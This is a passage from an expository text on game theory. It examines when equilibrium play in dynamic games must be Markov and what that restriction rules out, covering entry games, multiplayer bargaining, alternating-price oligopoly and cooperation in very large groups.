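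Bhaskar and colleagues apply this test to a repeated entry game. One incumbent faces a new challenger in every period, forever. Each challenger cares only about its own period and sees only what happened in the previous one, while the incumbent remembers everything. We use the payoffs of the one-period entry game and δ = 0.9. (The paper's payoffs are the same apart from a constant for each player, if we set its cost of fighting to 1.)

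An ordinary trigger strategy does not deter entry here. Suppose challengers enter only if the incumbent acquiesced in the previous period. Fighting then keeps out the next challenger, so the incumbent's best reply is to fight every time, even if it acquiesced before. But a challenger who expects a fight should stay out even after the incumbent has acquiesced. And if challengers always stay out, the incumbent loses nothing by acquiescing to one that enters by mistake.

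Entry can be deterred if players randomise:

- **The incumbent** fights half the time, whatever happened before.
- **Challengers** enter with probability 5/9 if the incumbent acquiesced in the previous period, and otherwise stay out.

A challenger expects 0 from entering, the same as from staying out, so it is willing to do either. For the incumbent, fighting lowers its payoff by 1 now but avoids a 5/9 chance of entry next period. That entry would lower its payoff by 2, so avoiding the chance is worth 0.9 × 5/9 × 2 = 1, and the incumbent is also indifferent. Nobody enters as long as the players follow this equilibrium, and the incumbent gets 20 in total, compared with 10 if every challenger entered. In many similar equilibria, challengers enter with probability *p* after a fight or a quiet period and *p* + 5/9 after an acquiescence.

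These equilibria are odd because a challenger behaves differently after an acquiescence with no reason of its own to do so. It expects the same response from the incumbent whatever happened last period.

Now suppose that in each period a small random shock, between 0 and 0.01, is added to the challenger's payoff from staying out, and another to the incumbent's payoff from fighting. Each player sees only its own shock, just before choosing.

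1. The next challenger will see only what happens in this period. When the incumbent decides whether to fight, events in earlier periods therefore make no difference to what it can gain. An exact tie has probability zero, so the incumbent ignores those events.
2. The current challenger knows this, so it expects the same response whatever it saw last period. An exact tie again has probability zero, so the challenger ignores what it saw.
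3. The same holds for every later challenger, so fighting deters nobody. The incumbent gets at most 0.01 from fighting and 1 from acquiescing, so it always acquiesces, and every challenger enters.

The incumbent's total drops to 10 however small the shocks are. The equilibrium of matching pennies survives because each player needs only one rule for turning shocks into actions. A challenger in the entry game would need two rules, one after an acquiescence and one otherwise, although it faces the same choice in both cases.

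### The general result

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium must be Markov if three conditions hold:

- **One mover at a time.** No two players choose simultaneously.
- **Bounded memory.** Every player, except possibly one, lives for a limited number of periods and cannot observe what happened earlier.
- **Survival under shocks.** Some sequence of games with ever smaller private shocks has equilibria that approach this one. The shocks are independent across players and periods.

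The 2012 paper by Bhaskar and colleagues covers players who live forever but use strategies that depend on only a limited number of past periods. Its central step is to suppose that a player reacts to an event that happened 10 periods ago and no longer affects payoffs. Shocks rule out ties, so the player must have a definite reason to react. The only possible reason is that someone else will react to the same event later, when it is at least 11 periods old. That player needs a similar reason, and so on without end, so at least two players need unlimited memory.

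If both sides have unlimited memory, a version of the mixed entry equilibrium does survive shocks. Behaviour then depends on how many times in a row the incumbent has just acquiesced. The probability of a fight varies very slightly with this number, which gives challengers a reason to vary their behaviour with it too.

The test does not rule out randomised behaviour in general, because Doraszelski and Escobar showed that stationary Markov equilibria of finite games survive shocks for almost all payoffs. We could get the Markov conclusion more easily by requiring every action to be strictly better than the alternatives, but that would exclude every mixed equilibrium. The game in which two players keep or send the move would then have no stationary equilibrium.

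### How restrictive is bounded memory?

Bhaskar and colleagues consider bounded memory a mild assumption. Economists usually model a firm as a single player that lives forever, but a real firm has a succession of managers and owners, none of whom saw everything that came before.

The model, however, assumes that players cannot tell their successors what happened, when in reality they can. Bhaskar and colleagues reply that saying nothing is always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by informing a successor if everyone else ignores the distant past. They also conjecture that buyers would not believe owners who sell their firms, because if the price of a firm depended on its history, every seller would report whichever history raised the price.

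It is harder to argue that players should ignore a public record. Suppose a register shows whether the incumbent has ever acquiesced. The incumbent fights entrants while its record is clean and acquiesces once the record shows that it has done so before. Challengers stay out only while the record is clean. With a clean record, fighting an entrant is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the incumbent, and acquiescing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Every player strictly prefers to follow this plan, so small shocks do not change what they do.

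Bhaskar and colleagues discuss an example of this kind. In their framework, the register can be part of the state, so the equilibrium is Markov and their theorem allows it. Under Maskin and Tirole's definition, the equilibrium is not Markov, because the register does not affect payoffs. The theorem therefore supports Maskin and Tirole's restriction only if no such permanent record exists. If the register showed only the previous period, shocks would again destroy the equilibrium.

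A summary of recent events can also preserve information about older ones. In another of their examples, each generation can give up 1 so that the generation before it gets 2. Each generation sees only how many of the previous two contributed, and it contributes only if both did. As long as everyone follows this rule, a generation that contributes gives up 1 and gets 2 from the next generation.

Suppose a generation sees that only one of the previous two generations contributed. If it believes that the more recent one did not, its own contribution would leave the next generation with a count of one, and so would bring nothing in return. It therefore does not contribute, and neither does any later generation. These incentives are strict, so cooperation survives shocks, although nobody contributes in the only Markov equilibrium. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires that players' information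 about each period depend only on that period's actions.

When players choose from a continuous range, such as any quantity of output, the shocks must also shift the best choice steadily in one direction. Random changes in a firm's costs do this when firms take turns setting quantities. They may not do so when firms take turns setting prices for identical products, because a firm that charges more than its rival sells nothing, so its costs do not matter in that period.

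### Why simultaneous moves break the proof

When two players move at the same time, each can have a reason to remember an event because the other is reacting to it then, so the chain of ever longer memories does not start.

Bhaskar and colleagues show this with a version of the entry game in which the incumbent has to choose before it knows whether the challenger will enter. Suppose that preparing to fight costs the incumbent 1 even if nobody enters:

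| | Incumbent: Acquiesce | Incumbent: Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger: In | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Challenger: Out | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

In a single period, the only Nash equilibrium is In with Acquiesce. In the repeated game, suppose the challenger chooses Out and the incumbent chooses Fight in the first period and after any period in which both choices were made. Otherwise, they choose In and Acquiesce. With δ = 0.9, the incumbent gets 20 by following this rule and 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 by deviating. A challenger strictly prefers to stay out when it expects a fight and to enter when it does not. Small shocks therefore leave this equilibrium intact, although it is not Markov and each challenger remembers only one period.

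The repeated prisoner's dilemma works the same way. Players can support cooperation by cooperating in the first round and after any round in which both cooperated, and defecting otherwise. They need to remember only one round, and every choice is strict when δ is above 1/3. Mailath and Olszewski went further in 2011 and proved a folk theorem using strict strategies with limited memory. Shocks and limited memory alone therefore do not justify the Markov restriction in the game where it has the largest effect.

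Peski found different conditions under which limited memory does lead to Markov behaviour in repeated games with simultaneous moves. Players must receive a rich variety of private signals about what the others did, and must sort past events into finitely many groups. These conditions do not cover games in which everyone sees everyone else's actions.

### When memory is costly

Players might also ignore the past because remembering it takes effort. *Asynchronous choice and Markov equilibria* (Bhaskar and Vega-Redondo, 2002) studies repeated games in which players move at different times and have their payoffs reduced by an amount that depends on how far back they must remember to follow their strategy. If all strategies have finite memory, every Nash equilibrium is Markov. If the same limit on memory also applies to all strategies, every rationalizable strategy is Markov too. A strategy is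 rationalizable if a player could justify it by assuming that everyone is rational, everyone believes this, and so on.

An earlier version by Bhaskar and Vega-Redondo (1998) sets out the proof for two players who take turns. The state is the action to which the other player is currently committed. Suppose player 1 looks back at most five moves beyond the state. When player 2 moves, anything five moves beyond the state will be too old to affect player 1 by the time player 1 moves again. Player 2 therefore gains nothing from looking back more than four moves, and stops at four to avoid the cost. Player 1 then needs to look back at most three, and so on until both respond only to the state. The cost can be tiny, and if memory is finite, it need only break ties between strategies with equal payoffs.

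The 1998 version also shows that memory costs can favour efficient outcomes. Suppose two firms each choose technical standard A or B. They get 3 each if both use A, 2 each if both use B and nothing if their standards differ. If they move simultaneously, both using B forever is an equilibrium. If they take turns, are patient enough and choose optimally even after unexpected histories, they both use A in every equilibrium with memory costs, except possibly in the first two periods. A firm that switches to A loses a little until the other firm's turn, but the other firm then has good reason to follow.

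When players move simultaneously, the effect of complexity costs depends on how players weigh them against being prepared for deviations. Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1988 that these costs can remove many equilibria if players consider only what happens on the equilibrium path. A player whose opponent never defects could simplify its strategy by dropping the punishment, but then the opponent would defect. Ehud Kalai and Alejandro Neme showed in 1992 that the usual folk theorem holds again if players must also behave optimally after a single deviation, because keeping the punishment is then worth the added complexity.

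*Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* (Chatterjee and Sabourian, 2000) studies a game in which *n* players must agree unanimously on how to divide something. Without complexity costs, a Nash equilibrium can support any division that gives everyone at least what they could get alone, and agreement may come late. If players prefer shorter memories when payoffs are equal, they agree by period *n* and their behaviour is stationary, but the range of possible divisions stays the same. For example, five players would agree within five periods, but one of them might get almost everything.

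Complexity costs alone do not narrow the range, because a very simple strategy can still contain a non-credible threat, such as refusing every offer below 90%. Chatterjee and Sabourian get a single division, that of the stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium, only when they also add noise. In *Efficiency in negotiation* (2005), Lee and Sabourian found that in two-player negotiations, a slight preference for simpler strategies leaves only efficient equilibria if the players are patient enough.

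### Convenience for researchers

Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that Markov strategies have practical advantages. Suppose an economist wants to estimate how often a firm cuts its price in a market with ten states. If the firm uses a Markov strategy, there are ten probabilities to estimate, one for each state. If the firm may also respond to whether it and its one rival cut their prices in each of the last three months, each state has 4³ = 64 possible recent histories, which makes 640 probabilities. Few data sets are large enough to estimate that many. Markov models are also easy to simulate, for example to predict the effects of a merger.

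Maskin and Tirole add that researchers can test the restriction. If last month's prices help predict this month's in a given state, firms may be responding to the past, or the economist may have left something out of the state, such as a cost that only the firms can see. The data may not distinguish between these explanations.

The restriction does not always give sharp predictions either. *Existence and indeterminacy of Markovian equilibria in dynamic bargaining games* (Anesi and Duggan, 2018) studies negotiations in which each period's decision becomes the starting point for the next, as when a law stays in force until a legislature changes it. Under fairly weak conditions, these games have a continuum of stationary Markov perfect equilibria when players are patient, and play can settle on different policies in different equilibria.

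### Beliefs that never learn

Ariel Rubinstein objected that stationary strategies are less simple than they look. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), he argues that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal, such as what others expect the player to do.

Rubinstein's example is a bargainer whose stationary strategy is to demand 50% in every period. Suppose this player instead demands 60% for 17 periods in a row. In equilibrium, the other player must still expect a demand of 50% next time. But anyone who thought the bargainer followed a simple, fixed rule would by now expect 60%. The assumption of simple behaviour is therefore oddly combined with beliefs that do not respond to experience.

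Maskin and Tirole sympathise with this view but do not regard it as a criticism of Markov strategies. They reply that Rubinstein's example suggests a game in which the players do not know each other's preferences. The right concept would then be Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players update their beliefs about those preferences from each other's actions.

Suppose the other player initially believes there is a 1% chance that the bargainer is a stubborn type who always demands 60%. An ordinary type demands 60% only by mistake, one time in ten. After three demands of 60% in a row, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the stubborn type to 91%. That probability is part of the state, so players with Markov strategies can respond to it.

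The reply works if players start with some doubt, but it loses some of the simplicity that Maskin and Tirole value, because players must keep track of beliefs. If they start with no doubt, Rubinstein's objection stands, and it also applies to subgame perfection, which has the same difficulty with a player who passes 50 times in a centipede game.

### Which games the arguments cover

Subgame consistency applies to any game in which we can identify equivalent subgames, but players have to accept it as a principle. The arguments from shocks and memory costs derive Markov behaviour from weaker assumptions but cover fewer games.

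| Game | Arguments that lead to Markov behaviour |
|---|---|
| Entry, exit and investment decisions made one at a time | Shocks with bounded memory |
| Two firms that take turns to set quantities | Shocks with bounded memory, or memory costs |
| Two firms that take turns to price identical products | Memory costs |
| Bargaining in which players respond to offers in turn | Shocks with bounded memory |
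| Repeated prisoner's dilemma or shared fishery with simultaneous choices | Neither |

Many models of industry combine several of these games. Bhaskar and colleagues think their argument suits a firm's decisions to invest, enter or leave, because rivals can often see these decisions before making their own. They find the Markov assumption less compelling for day-to-day price competition.

They also point out that economists often assume simultaneous moves out of convention, since important decisions rarely happen at the same instant. But a difference in timing is not enough for their theorem. If one firm sets its price on Monday and another sets its own on Tuesday without having seen the first firm's price, they are in the same position as if they had moved together.

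## What do Markov strategies rule out?

The Markov restriction removes cooperation from the repeated prisoner's dilemma and trigger-strategy agreements from the fishery. Its effect can be even larger in bargaining among three or more players, where history-dependent strategies can support any division while Markov strategies may support only one.

### Three players dividing a pie

Suppose three players must divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and players 2 and 3 accept or reject it one after the other. If either rejects it, player 2 makes the next proposal. The turn to propose passes to player 3 after another rejection, then back to player 1, and so on. All three players have the discount factor δ.

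In a Markov equilibrium, a responder considers only the current offer and whose turn it is to propose next. Let *x* be the share that a proposer gets. Player 2 could reject and get *x* one period later, so player 1 must offer them at least δ*x*. After a rejection, player 3 would be next in line and get δ*x*, so player 3 accepts δ²*x* now. The shares add up to 1, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ + δ²). With δ = 0.9, the three players get 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299.

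No other division is possible in a Markov equilibrium, even if strategies can depend on the date. If two such equilibria gave a player different shares, the difference would have to grow by a factor of 1/δ each period. That cannot continue, because shares lie between 0 and 1.

Avner Shaked found that history-dependent strategies can support any division if δ is above 1/2. He never published the result, but Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) present it in *Bargaining and markets*. The players keep a target division in mind, which each proposer offers and the others accept. If a proposer asks for more than the target gives them, their proposal must give at least one of the other two less than half the pie. The target then changes to give that player everything.

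Suppose the target gives the whole pie to player 3, but player 1 proposes to keep 0.2 and give the others 0.4 each. The new target gives everything to player 2, who gets 0.4 by accepting and 0.9 by rejecting. Player 2 therefore rejects, and player 1 ends up with nothing.

Player 2 then claims the whole pie, and the others have no reason to refuse. If player 3 rejects the proposal, they propose next but are supposed to offer everything to player 2. Asking for more would only transfer the reward to someone else. A proposer who changes the offer without asking for more leaves the target unchanged and also gains nothing.

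This is easier with more players. If a proposer among *n* players asks for a positive share, at least one of the others gets less than 1/(*n* − 1), so the same strategies work whenever δ is at least 1/(*n* − 1). That threshold is 1/9 with ten players and would be 1 with two. Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that the two-player game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The order of voting also matters. Carvalho (2015) reports in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* that a construction by Herrero requires δ > 1/2, while one by Haller, in which the responders vote at the same time, works for any δ.

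With simultaneous votes, Markov strategies can support any division too. Suppose that, regardless of what happened before, everyone proposes the same division and rejects any other. When one responder rejects an offer, the other's vote makes no difference, so neither responder gains by changing their vote. A proposer who offers something else only delays the agreement.

Carvalho also describes an equilibrium in which players never agree, because each proposer demands the whole pie and each responder accepts only an offer of the whole pie. These strategies are stationary too, so the Markov restriction selects a single division only when responders answer in turn.

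### Majority rule

Legislatures usually need only a majority to pass a proposal. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) introduced a model in which a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a budget of 1 among *n* members, where *n* is odd. If a majority votes for the proposal, the game ends. Otherwise, a new random draw determines the next proposer.

Suppose there are five members and δ = 0.9. In a symmetric stationary equilibrium, each expects to get 1/5 before the draw, so rejecting a proposal is worth 0.9/5 = 0.18. The proposer needs two other votes, so it offers two members 0.18 each and keeps 0.64. The other two get nothing. Cho and Duggan (2003) report in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem* that Eraslan proved in 2002 that this is the only stationary equilibrium.

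In a larger legislature, the proposer still keeps more than half. With 101 members, the proposer keeps 0.55 and gives 50 partners about 0.009 each.

If members respond to past proposals, they can support any division, including an equal one. Suppose each proposer is expected to offer every member 0.2, but one tries to keep 0.64. A majority rejects this, and the next proposal gives the deviator nothing.

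The members can always find such a majority. Whatever the deviator proposes, the other four get at most 1 in total, so the three with the smallest offers together get at most 0.75. The next period's budget is worth 0.9 today, which is enough to give each of those three more than the deviator offered. If the next proposer refuses to reward them, the members punish that proposer instead.

This calculation requires only that δ be above 0.75, but Baron and Ferejohn's published condition is stricter. The notes in *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) give it as

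δ > (*n* + 2)/[2(*n* − 1)], with *n* at least 5.

For five members, the threshold is 0.875, so δ = 0.9 is high enough. The threshold falls towards 1/2 as the legislature grows.

With three members the formula gives 1.25, so the theorem does not apply. *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining* (2013) covers that case. It shows that any division that gives all three members something can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium at some discount factor. Agreement can also take arbitrarily long.

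### When memory makes little difference

The result changes if legislators choose a policy instead of dividing money. Suppose five members favour tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each prefers rates closer to their own favourite and dislikes risk. As before, a random member proposes a rate and a majority decides.

A proposal of 30% always passes, because no majority can gain by rejecting it. If members expect the rate to average 35% after a rejection, those who favour 10%, 20% and 30% would all rather have 30% now. If members expect an average below 30%, those who favour 30%, 40% and 50% would rather have 30%. When members divide money, by contrast, some majority always prefers another division.

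Cho and Duggan prove that, as members become very patient, every policy that can pass in a subgame-perfect equilibrium approaches the median member's favourite. They assume that members do not randomise, that they vote in turn and that each always has some chance of proposing. Members may base their choices on the whole history, but doing so hardly changes which policies can pass. Earlier work had found the same limit for stationary equilibria, so the Markov restriction rules out little here.

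### The folk theorem for stochastic games

In bargaining, the game ends once the players agree. For stochastic games that continue forever, Prajit Dutta proved a general folk theorem in 1995. Suppose that three conditions hold for very patient players:

- The feasible average payoffs are the same from every starting state.
- Each player's minmax payoff is also the same from every starting state. (Here the others try to hold down the player's average over the whole game, including any effect on future states.)
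- The set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

Patient players can then get any feasible payoffs above the minmax level in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as in repeated games.

The starting state matters less as players become more patient. If restoring a good state takes ten periods, those periods carry 65% of the total weight at δ = 0.9 but only 1% at δ = 0.999. A fishery can fail to meet the conditions, because players who start with no fish may never be able to catch any.

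Johannes Hörner, Takuo Sugaya, Satoru Takahashi and Nicolas Vieille extended the theorem in 2011 to games in which players see only public signals of each other's actions. The signals must be informative enough for players to detect deviations and tell deviators apart. Bernard explains in *Continuous-Time Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that their method also requires the limiting equilibrium payoffs to be the same from every starting state. This holds, for example, if the state process is irreducible, meaning that play can always get from any state to any other, though Dutta's condition is weaker.

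The two-state prisoner's dilemma shows how many payoffs the Markov restriction can rule out. The players can reach the good state from the bad one by cooperating, and the minmax payoff is 0 in both states. Patient players can therefore each average any amount between 0 and 2 in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But at δ = 0.99, the game's five symmetric stationary equilibria each give an average payoff of either at most 0.02 or at least 1.99, whichever state the game starts in.

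Bernard studies one option between the two extremes, semi-stationary equilibria, in which players remember the sequence of states but ignore other signals of what their opponents did. For example, if two groups compete for power, their behaviour may depend on how often power has changed hands. Semi-stationary strategies permit at least as many equilibrium payoffs as stationary Markov strategies do, and at most as many as strategies that use the whole public history.

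### High prices without memory

Markov play can also be cooperative when actions affect the future state. Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988) studies two firms that sell identical products and take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two periods. When a firm moves, the state is its rival's current price.

In their example, customers buy 1 − *p* units at price *p*, and production costs nothing. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices share it. Only seven prices are possible. The table gives total profit at each price, in units of 1/36, and a firm's reply to that price in two equilibria.

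| Rival's price | Total profit | Reply in the steady equilibrium | Reply in the cyclical equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 9 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 1/6 or 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 5/6 |

Where the table lists two replies, the firm randomises between them. Both equilibria exist at δ = 0.9.

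In the steady equilibrium, both firms charge the monopoly price of 1/2 forever. Each earns 4.5 per period, which has a present value of 45. If a firm cuts its price to 1/3, it earns 8 immediately, but its rival then cuts to 1/6 and the firm earns nothing in the next period. It can then do no better than return to 1/2, which leaves it without customers for another period. The present value is 40.8 for this deviation and 43 for cutting directly to 1/6, so both are worse than staying at 1/2.

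When the rival faces a price of 1/3, cutting to 1/6 is worth 43 and returning at once to 1/2 is worth 40.5. It cuts because that is the most profitable way to win back customers, and it does not need to remember who cut first.

In the cyclical equilibrium, the firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches zero. Each then waits for the other to raise its price, because the firm that waits can undercut the one that moves first. Eventually one of them raises its price, and the undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. A firm facing a price of 1/2 expects to earn about 26 in this equilibrium, compared with 45 in the steady one.

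Maskin and Tirole prove more general results for patient firms and small price steps. A steady price must bring in at least about four sevenths of monopoly profit. If the price were lower, a firm could gain by raising its price well above it. The rival would undercut the new price, but the market price would stay high long enough for the firm to recover its initial loss. In any symmetric equilibrium, including those with cycles, each firm averages at least about a quarter of monopoly profit.

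When the same firms set prices simultaneously in each period, Markov strategies leave them with almost no profit, because there is no earlier price to react to. In the same game, history-dependent strategies can support any total profit from zero to the monopoly level. When the firms alternate instead, Markov strategies rule out the low profits in that range but still allow the monopoly outcome.

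The result therefore depends on timing. Maskin and Tirole let the firms choose when to move, with each price still binding for two periods. Patient firms end up taking turns, because each earns more that way than by moving simultaneously. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, used computation to study other versions, including some with three firms and some with differentiated products, and found Edgeworth cycles in many of them.

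### Arbitrary equilibria or real behaviour?

The restriction to Markov strategies can be read as removing equilibria that have no basis in the game itself. In three-player bargaining, the same method of rewarding whoever rejects a deviant offer can support giving the whole pie to player 1, giving it all to player 3 or splitting it equally. A theory that allows all of these outcomes does not predict how the players will divide the pie.

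The strategies also require members of the legislature to know the current target, and therefore who deviated earlier. If δ represents the chance of re-election, new members may not know who deviated. Some members may also have only a weak reason to help punish a deviator, because they get nothing whether or not they take part.

Maskin and Tirole make a similar case for their price model. Their firms react to a price that still affects sales, not to old prices that matter only because rivals remember them. The outcome stays well away from competitive pricing even when the game has a known end, provided the game is long enough.

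The other reading is that the restriction assumes away the behaviour the theory should explain. Cho and Duggan point out that norms of history-dependent behaviour may develop in long-standing institutions. For example, a norm of equal shares is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with five members and δ = 0.9, but a researcher who considers only stationary strategies will predict shares of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. Markov strategies allow for reputation only if players are uncertain about one another.

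The bargaining results suggest a way to choose between the two readings. When patient legislators choose a tax rate, their incentives lead to almost the same policy with or without memory, so restricting them to Markov strategies changes little. But when they divide a budget, the prediction that the proposer keeps 0.64 of it comes largely from the restriction. A researcher who relies on that prediction needs some evidence that members cannot remember past play or cannot agree on how to treat a greedy proposer.

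Players restricted to Markov strategies may still need to agree on an equilibrium. The two firms could follow either the steady equilibrium or the cyclical one. If they could renegotiate, they would abandon a price war when another equilibrium was better for both. Under the same assumptions about patience and price steps, Maskin and Tirole found that only one symmetric Markov equilibrium survives renegotiation, and it leads to the monopoly price.

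### When memory helps without cooperation

Players may need memory even when they have nothing to gain from cooperating. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) studies players who do not know their discount factors exactly. They want strategies that remain nearly optimal, and payoffs that change little, when their estimates of those factors are slightly wrong.

The standard example is the Big Match, a two-player zero-sum game from 1957. Each day, player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to guess the choice. Player 1 gets a point for each correct guess. Once player 1 guesses 1, however, that day's result repeats forever, so player 1 gets a point every day if the guess was right and never gets another if it was wrong.

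For any known δ, player 1 can secure an average of 1/2 without memory by guessing 1 each day with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). At δ = 0.999, that is about once in 1,000 days. If player 1 guesses 1 at that rate when δ is really 0.99999, and player 2 always chooses 0, player 1 will probably make the fatal wrong guess within a few thousand days. That is early for such a patient player, so the average payoff falls to about 0.01.

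These two discount factors count as close in Neyman's framework because neither gives any single day more than a thousandth of the total weight. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the problem in 1968 with a strategy that depends on past play. Player 1 becomes more likely to guess 1 when player 2 has recently chosen 1 more often, and less likely when player 2 has been choosing 0. This secures nearly 1/2 for all sufficiently patient players.

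Neyman proves that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has robust strategies of this kind, although they may have to depend on history. Memoryless strategies are enough in some classes of games, including finite irreducible games with any number of players. In irreducible games, no single move can fix the rest of play the way a guess of 1 does in the Big Match.

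## Can a large group still punish one deviator?

In the fishery, threats could sustain the joint optimum with a thousand players at the same discount factor as with two, because everyone could calculate the exact total catch from the next period's stock. Large groups rarely have such exact information.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a game in which each of *N* players cooperates or defects in every period. A player's payoff is the share of players who cooperate, minus a cost if that player cooperates. We set the cost at 0.5, so each player gets 0.5 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. After each period, a public signal shows only whether anybody defected.

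Suppose the players cooperate until the signal shows a defection, and then defect forever. A defector saves the cost of 0.5, loses the 1/*N* that their own cooperation would have added to their payoff, and gives up 0.5 in every later period, so a discount factor δ of 0.5 is enough to deter defection for any *N*. One yes-or-no signal can support cooperation among ten million players because any one player can change it.

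### One mistake in a hundred

Now suppose that each player independently does the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time, and that the signal reflects what players actually do. With 1,000 players, only about one period in 23,000 has no mistaken defections, so cooperation ends almost immediately. A deliberate defection makes hardly any difference, because the signal would almost certainly have shown a defection anyway.

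A better signal might show whether more than 1% of the players defected. With a million players, mistakes cause about 10,000 defections per period, and this number typically varies by about 100. One more defection changes the signal in about 0.4% of periods. With δ = 0.9, all future cooperation is worth about 4.4 to a player. Even if a bad signal ended cooperation forever, a defector would gain almost 0.5 and lose only about 0.02 on average.

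At any fixed δ, cooperation fails once the group is large enough, even if the punishment is based on several periods of signals. For any fixed number of periods, the probability that one player's action changes the signals approaches zero as the group grows. Signals from the distant future matter little because players discount them.

### When players become negligible

Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990 proved early results of this kind. They assumed that a small change in the distribution of players' actions changes the probabilities of the public signals only slightly. Under this assumption, as the number of players grows and δ stays fixed, equilibrium play becomes nearly myopic, meaning players act almost as if the current period were the last. A signal that shows exactly whether anyone defected violates the assumption, but the assumption holds again if players make independent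 mistakes.

Observing each player separately does not always allow a large group to sustain cooperation. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, studied one large player facing many small ones whose actions are individually visible, but with noise. If the number of actions available to the large player stays bounded, then as the number of small players grows, the equilibria approach those of a game with a continuum of small players, in which no small player affects anyone else. For example, a government that monitors a million citizens but has only five policies to choose from cannot reward or punish each citizen separately.

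Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky also studied large games in which players are not anonymous, and found that play becomes nearly myopic when the number of possible signals stays fixed as the group grows.

These results let the number of players grow at a fixed δ, while the folk theorems let δ approach 1 with a fixed number of players. Neither kind of theorem covers a group of 1,000 players with δ = 0.99. Sugaya and Wolitzky let group size, patience and information vary together.

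### Measuring the group's information

They measure the group's information by its channel capacity, *C*. This is the most that one period's signal can reduce uncertainty about what the individual players did. Formally, let *X* be the list of everyone's individual results, including mistakes, and let *Y* be the signal. The information that *Y* gives about *X* is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = the sum over all *x* and *y* of P(*x*, *y*) log[P(*y* | *x*)/P(*y*)],

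and *C* is the largest value of *I* that the players could produce by any choice of actions.

A signal with *k* possible values has a capacity of at most log *k*, for any number of players. This limit is 0.69 for a yes-or-no signal and 6.9 for a price with 1,000 possible values. But if a website publishes a separate rating of each seller, the ratings' combined capacity can grow in proportion to the number of sellers.

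Suppose that each player's result is random and independent of the others', that every possible result has probability at least π whatever the player intends, and that each player's payoffs lie within a range of length *K*. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that:

*In every Nash equilibrium, the average gain from a one-period deviation is at most √[δ/(1 − δ) × C/N] × √2(1 − 2π)/π × K.*

The average covers all players and periods, with later periods discounted. When (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is large enough, the bound is close to zero, so play is nearly myopic.

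In the game above, this limits how often players can intend to cooperate. The table assumes a million players, a yes-or-no signal with a capacity of 0.69, and mistakes 10% of the time.

| δ | (1 − δ)*N*/*C* | Upper limit on intended cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 144,000 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 14,400 | 28% |
| 0.999 | 1,440 | 89% |

If players make mistakes only 1% of the time, the formula gives limits above 100% in all three rows, so it rules out nothing. Reaching the 8% limit at δ = 0.9 would then take more than 100 million players. The theorem therefore describes what happens as groups become very large, and its bound can be far from tight in smaller ones.

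### Why information per player matters

The proof combines three facts.

1. A player affects the signal only through their own result. If a deviation changes the signal's probabilities a lot, the signal must reveal a lot about that player's result.
2. The results are independent, so the amounts of information that the signal gives about each player add up to at most *C*. On average, it gives at most *C*/*N* per player. If one coin toss determined everyone's result, a single yes-or-no signal could reveal them all, and this step would fail.
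3. A deviation that barely changes the signal can have only a limited effect on a player's future payoffs.

The third fact comes from an earlier result by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. For every Nash equilibrium and every deviation,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability is the sum of [*p*(*y*) − *p*′(*y*)]²/*p*(*y*) over all signals *y*, where *p*(*y*) and *p*′(*y*) are the probabilities of *y* without and with the deviation. For example, if a deviation lowers the probability of a good signal from 0.5 to 0.4, its detectability is 0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.04.

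The square root arises because it is hard to make every period's behaviour matter. Suppose δ = 0.99 and the group reviews a player every 100 periods, punishing the player if fewer than half of 100 noisy reports are good. If each report is good about half the time, one report changes the outcome only about 8% of the time. Even if failing the review would lose the player 100 periods' worth of payoffs, each report changes the expected loss by only about eight periods' worth on average. The group can't make one report matter more without making others matter less.

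Earlier proofs treated incentives after each history separately. Their methods would show here that play is myopic when (1 − δ)²*N* is large relative to the logarithm of the number of signals. With δ = 0.99 and a yes-or-no signal, *N* would have to be much larger than 7,000. Under the new condition, *N* has to be much larger than 70, though how much larger depends on the mistake rate.

### What this means for the equilibrium concepts

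The theorem covers all Nash equilibria, so it also covers subgame-perfect and Markov perfect ones. It holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a mediator collects all of them and privately tells each player what to do.

In the game above, the only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection. When (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is large enough, players also defect almost all the time on average in every other Nash equilibrium. In that case, assuming Markov strategies barely changes the predicted level of cooperation, because noise prevents nearly all the cooperation that memory could otherwise support.

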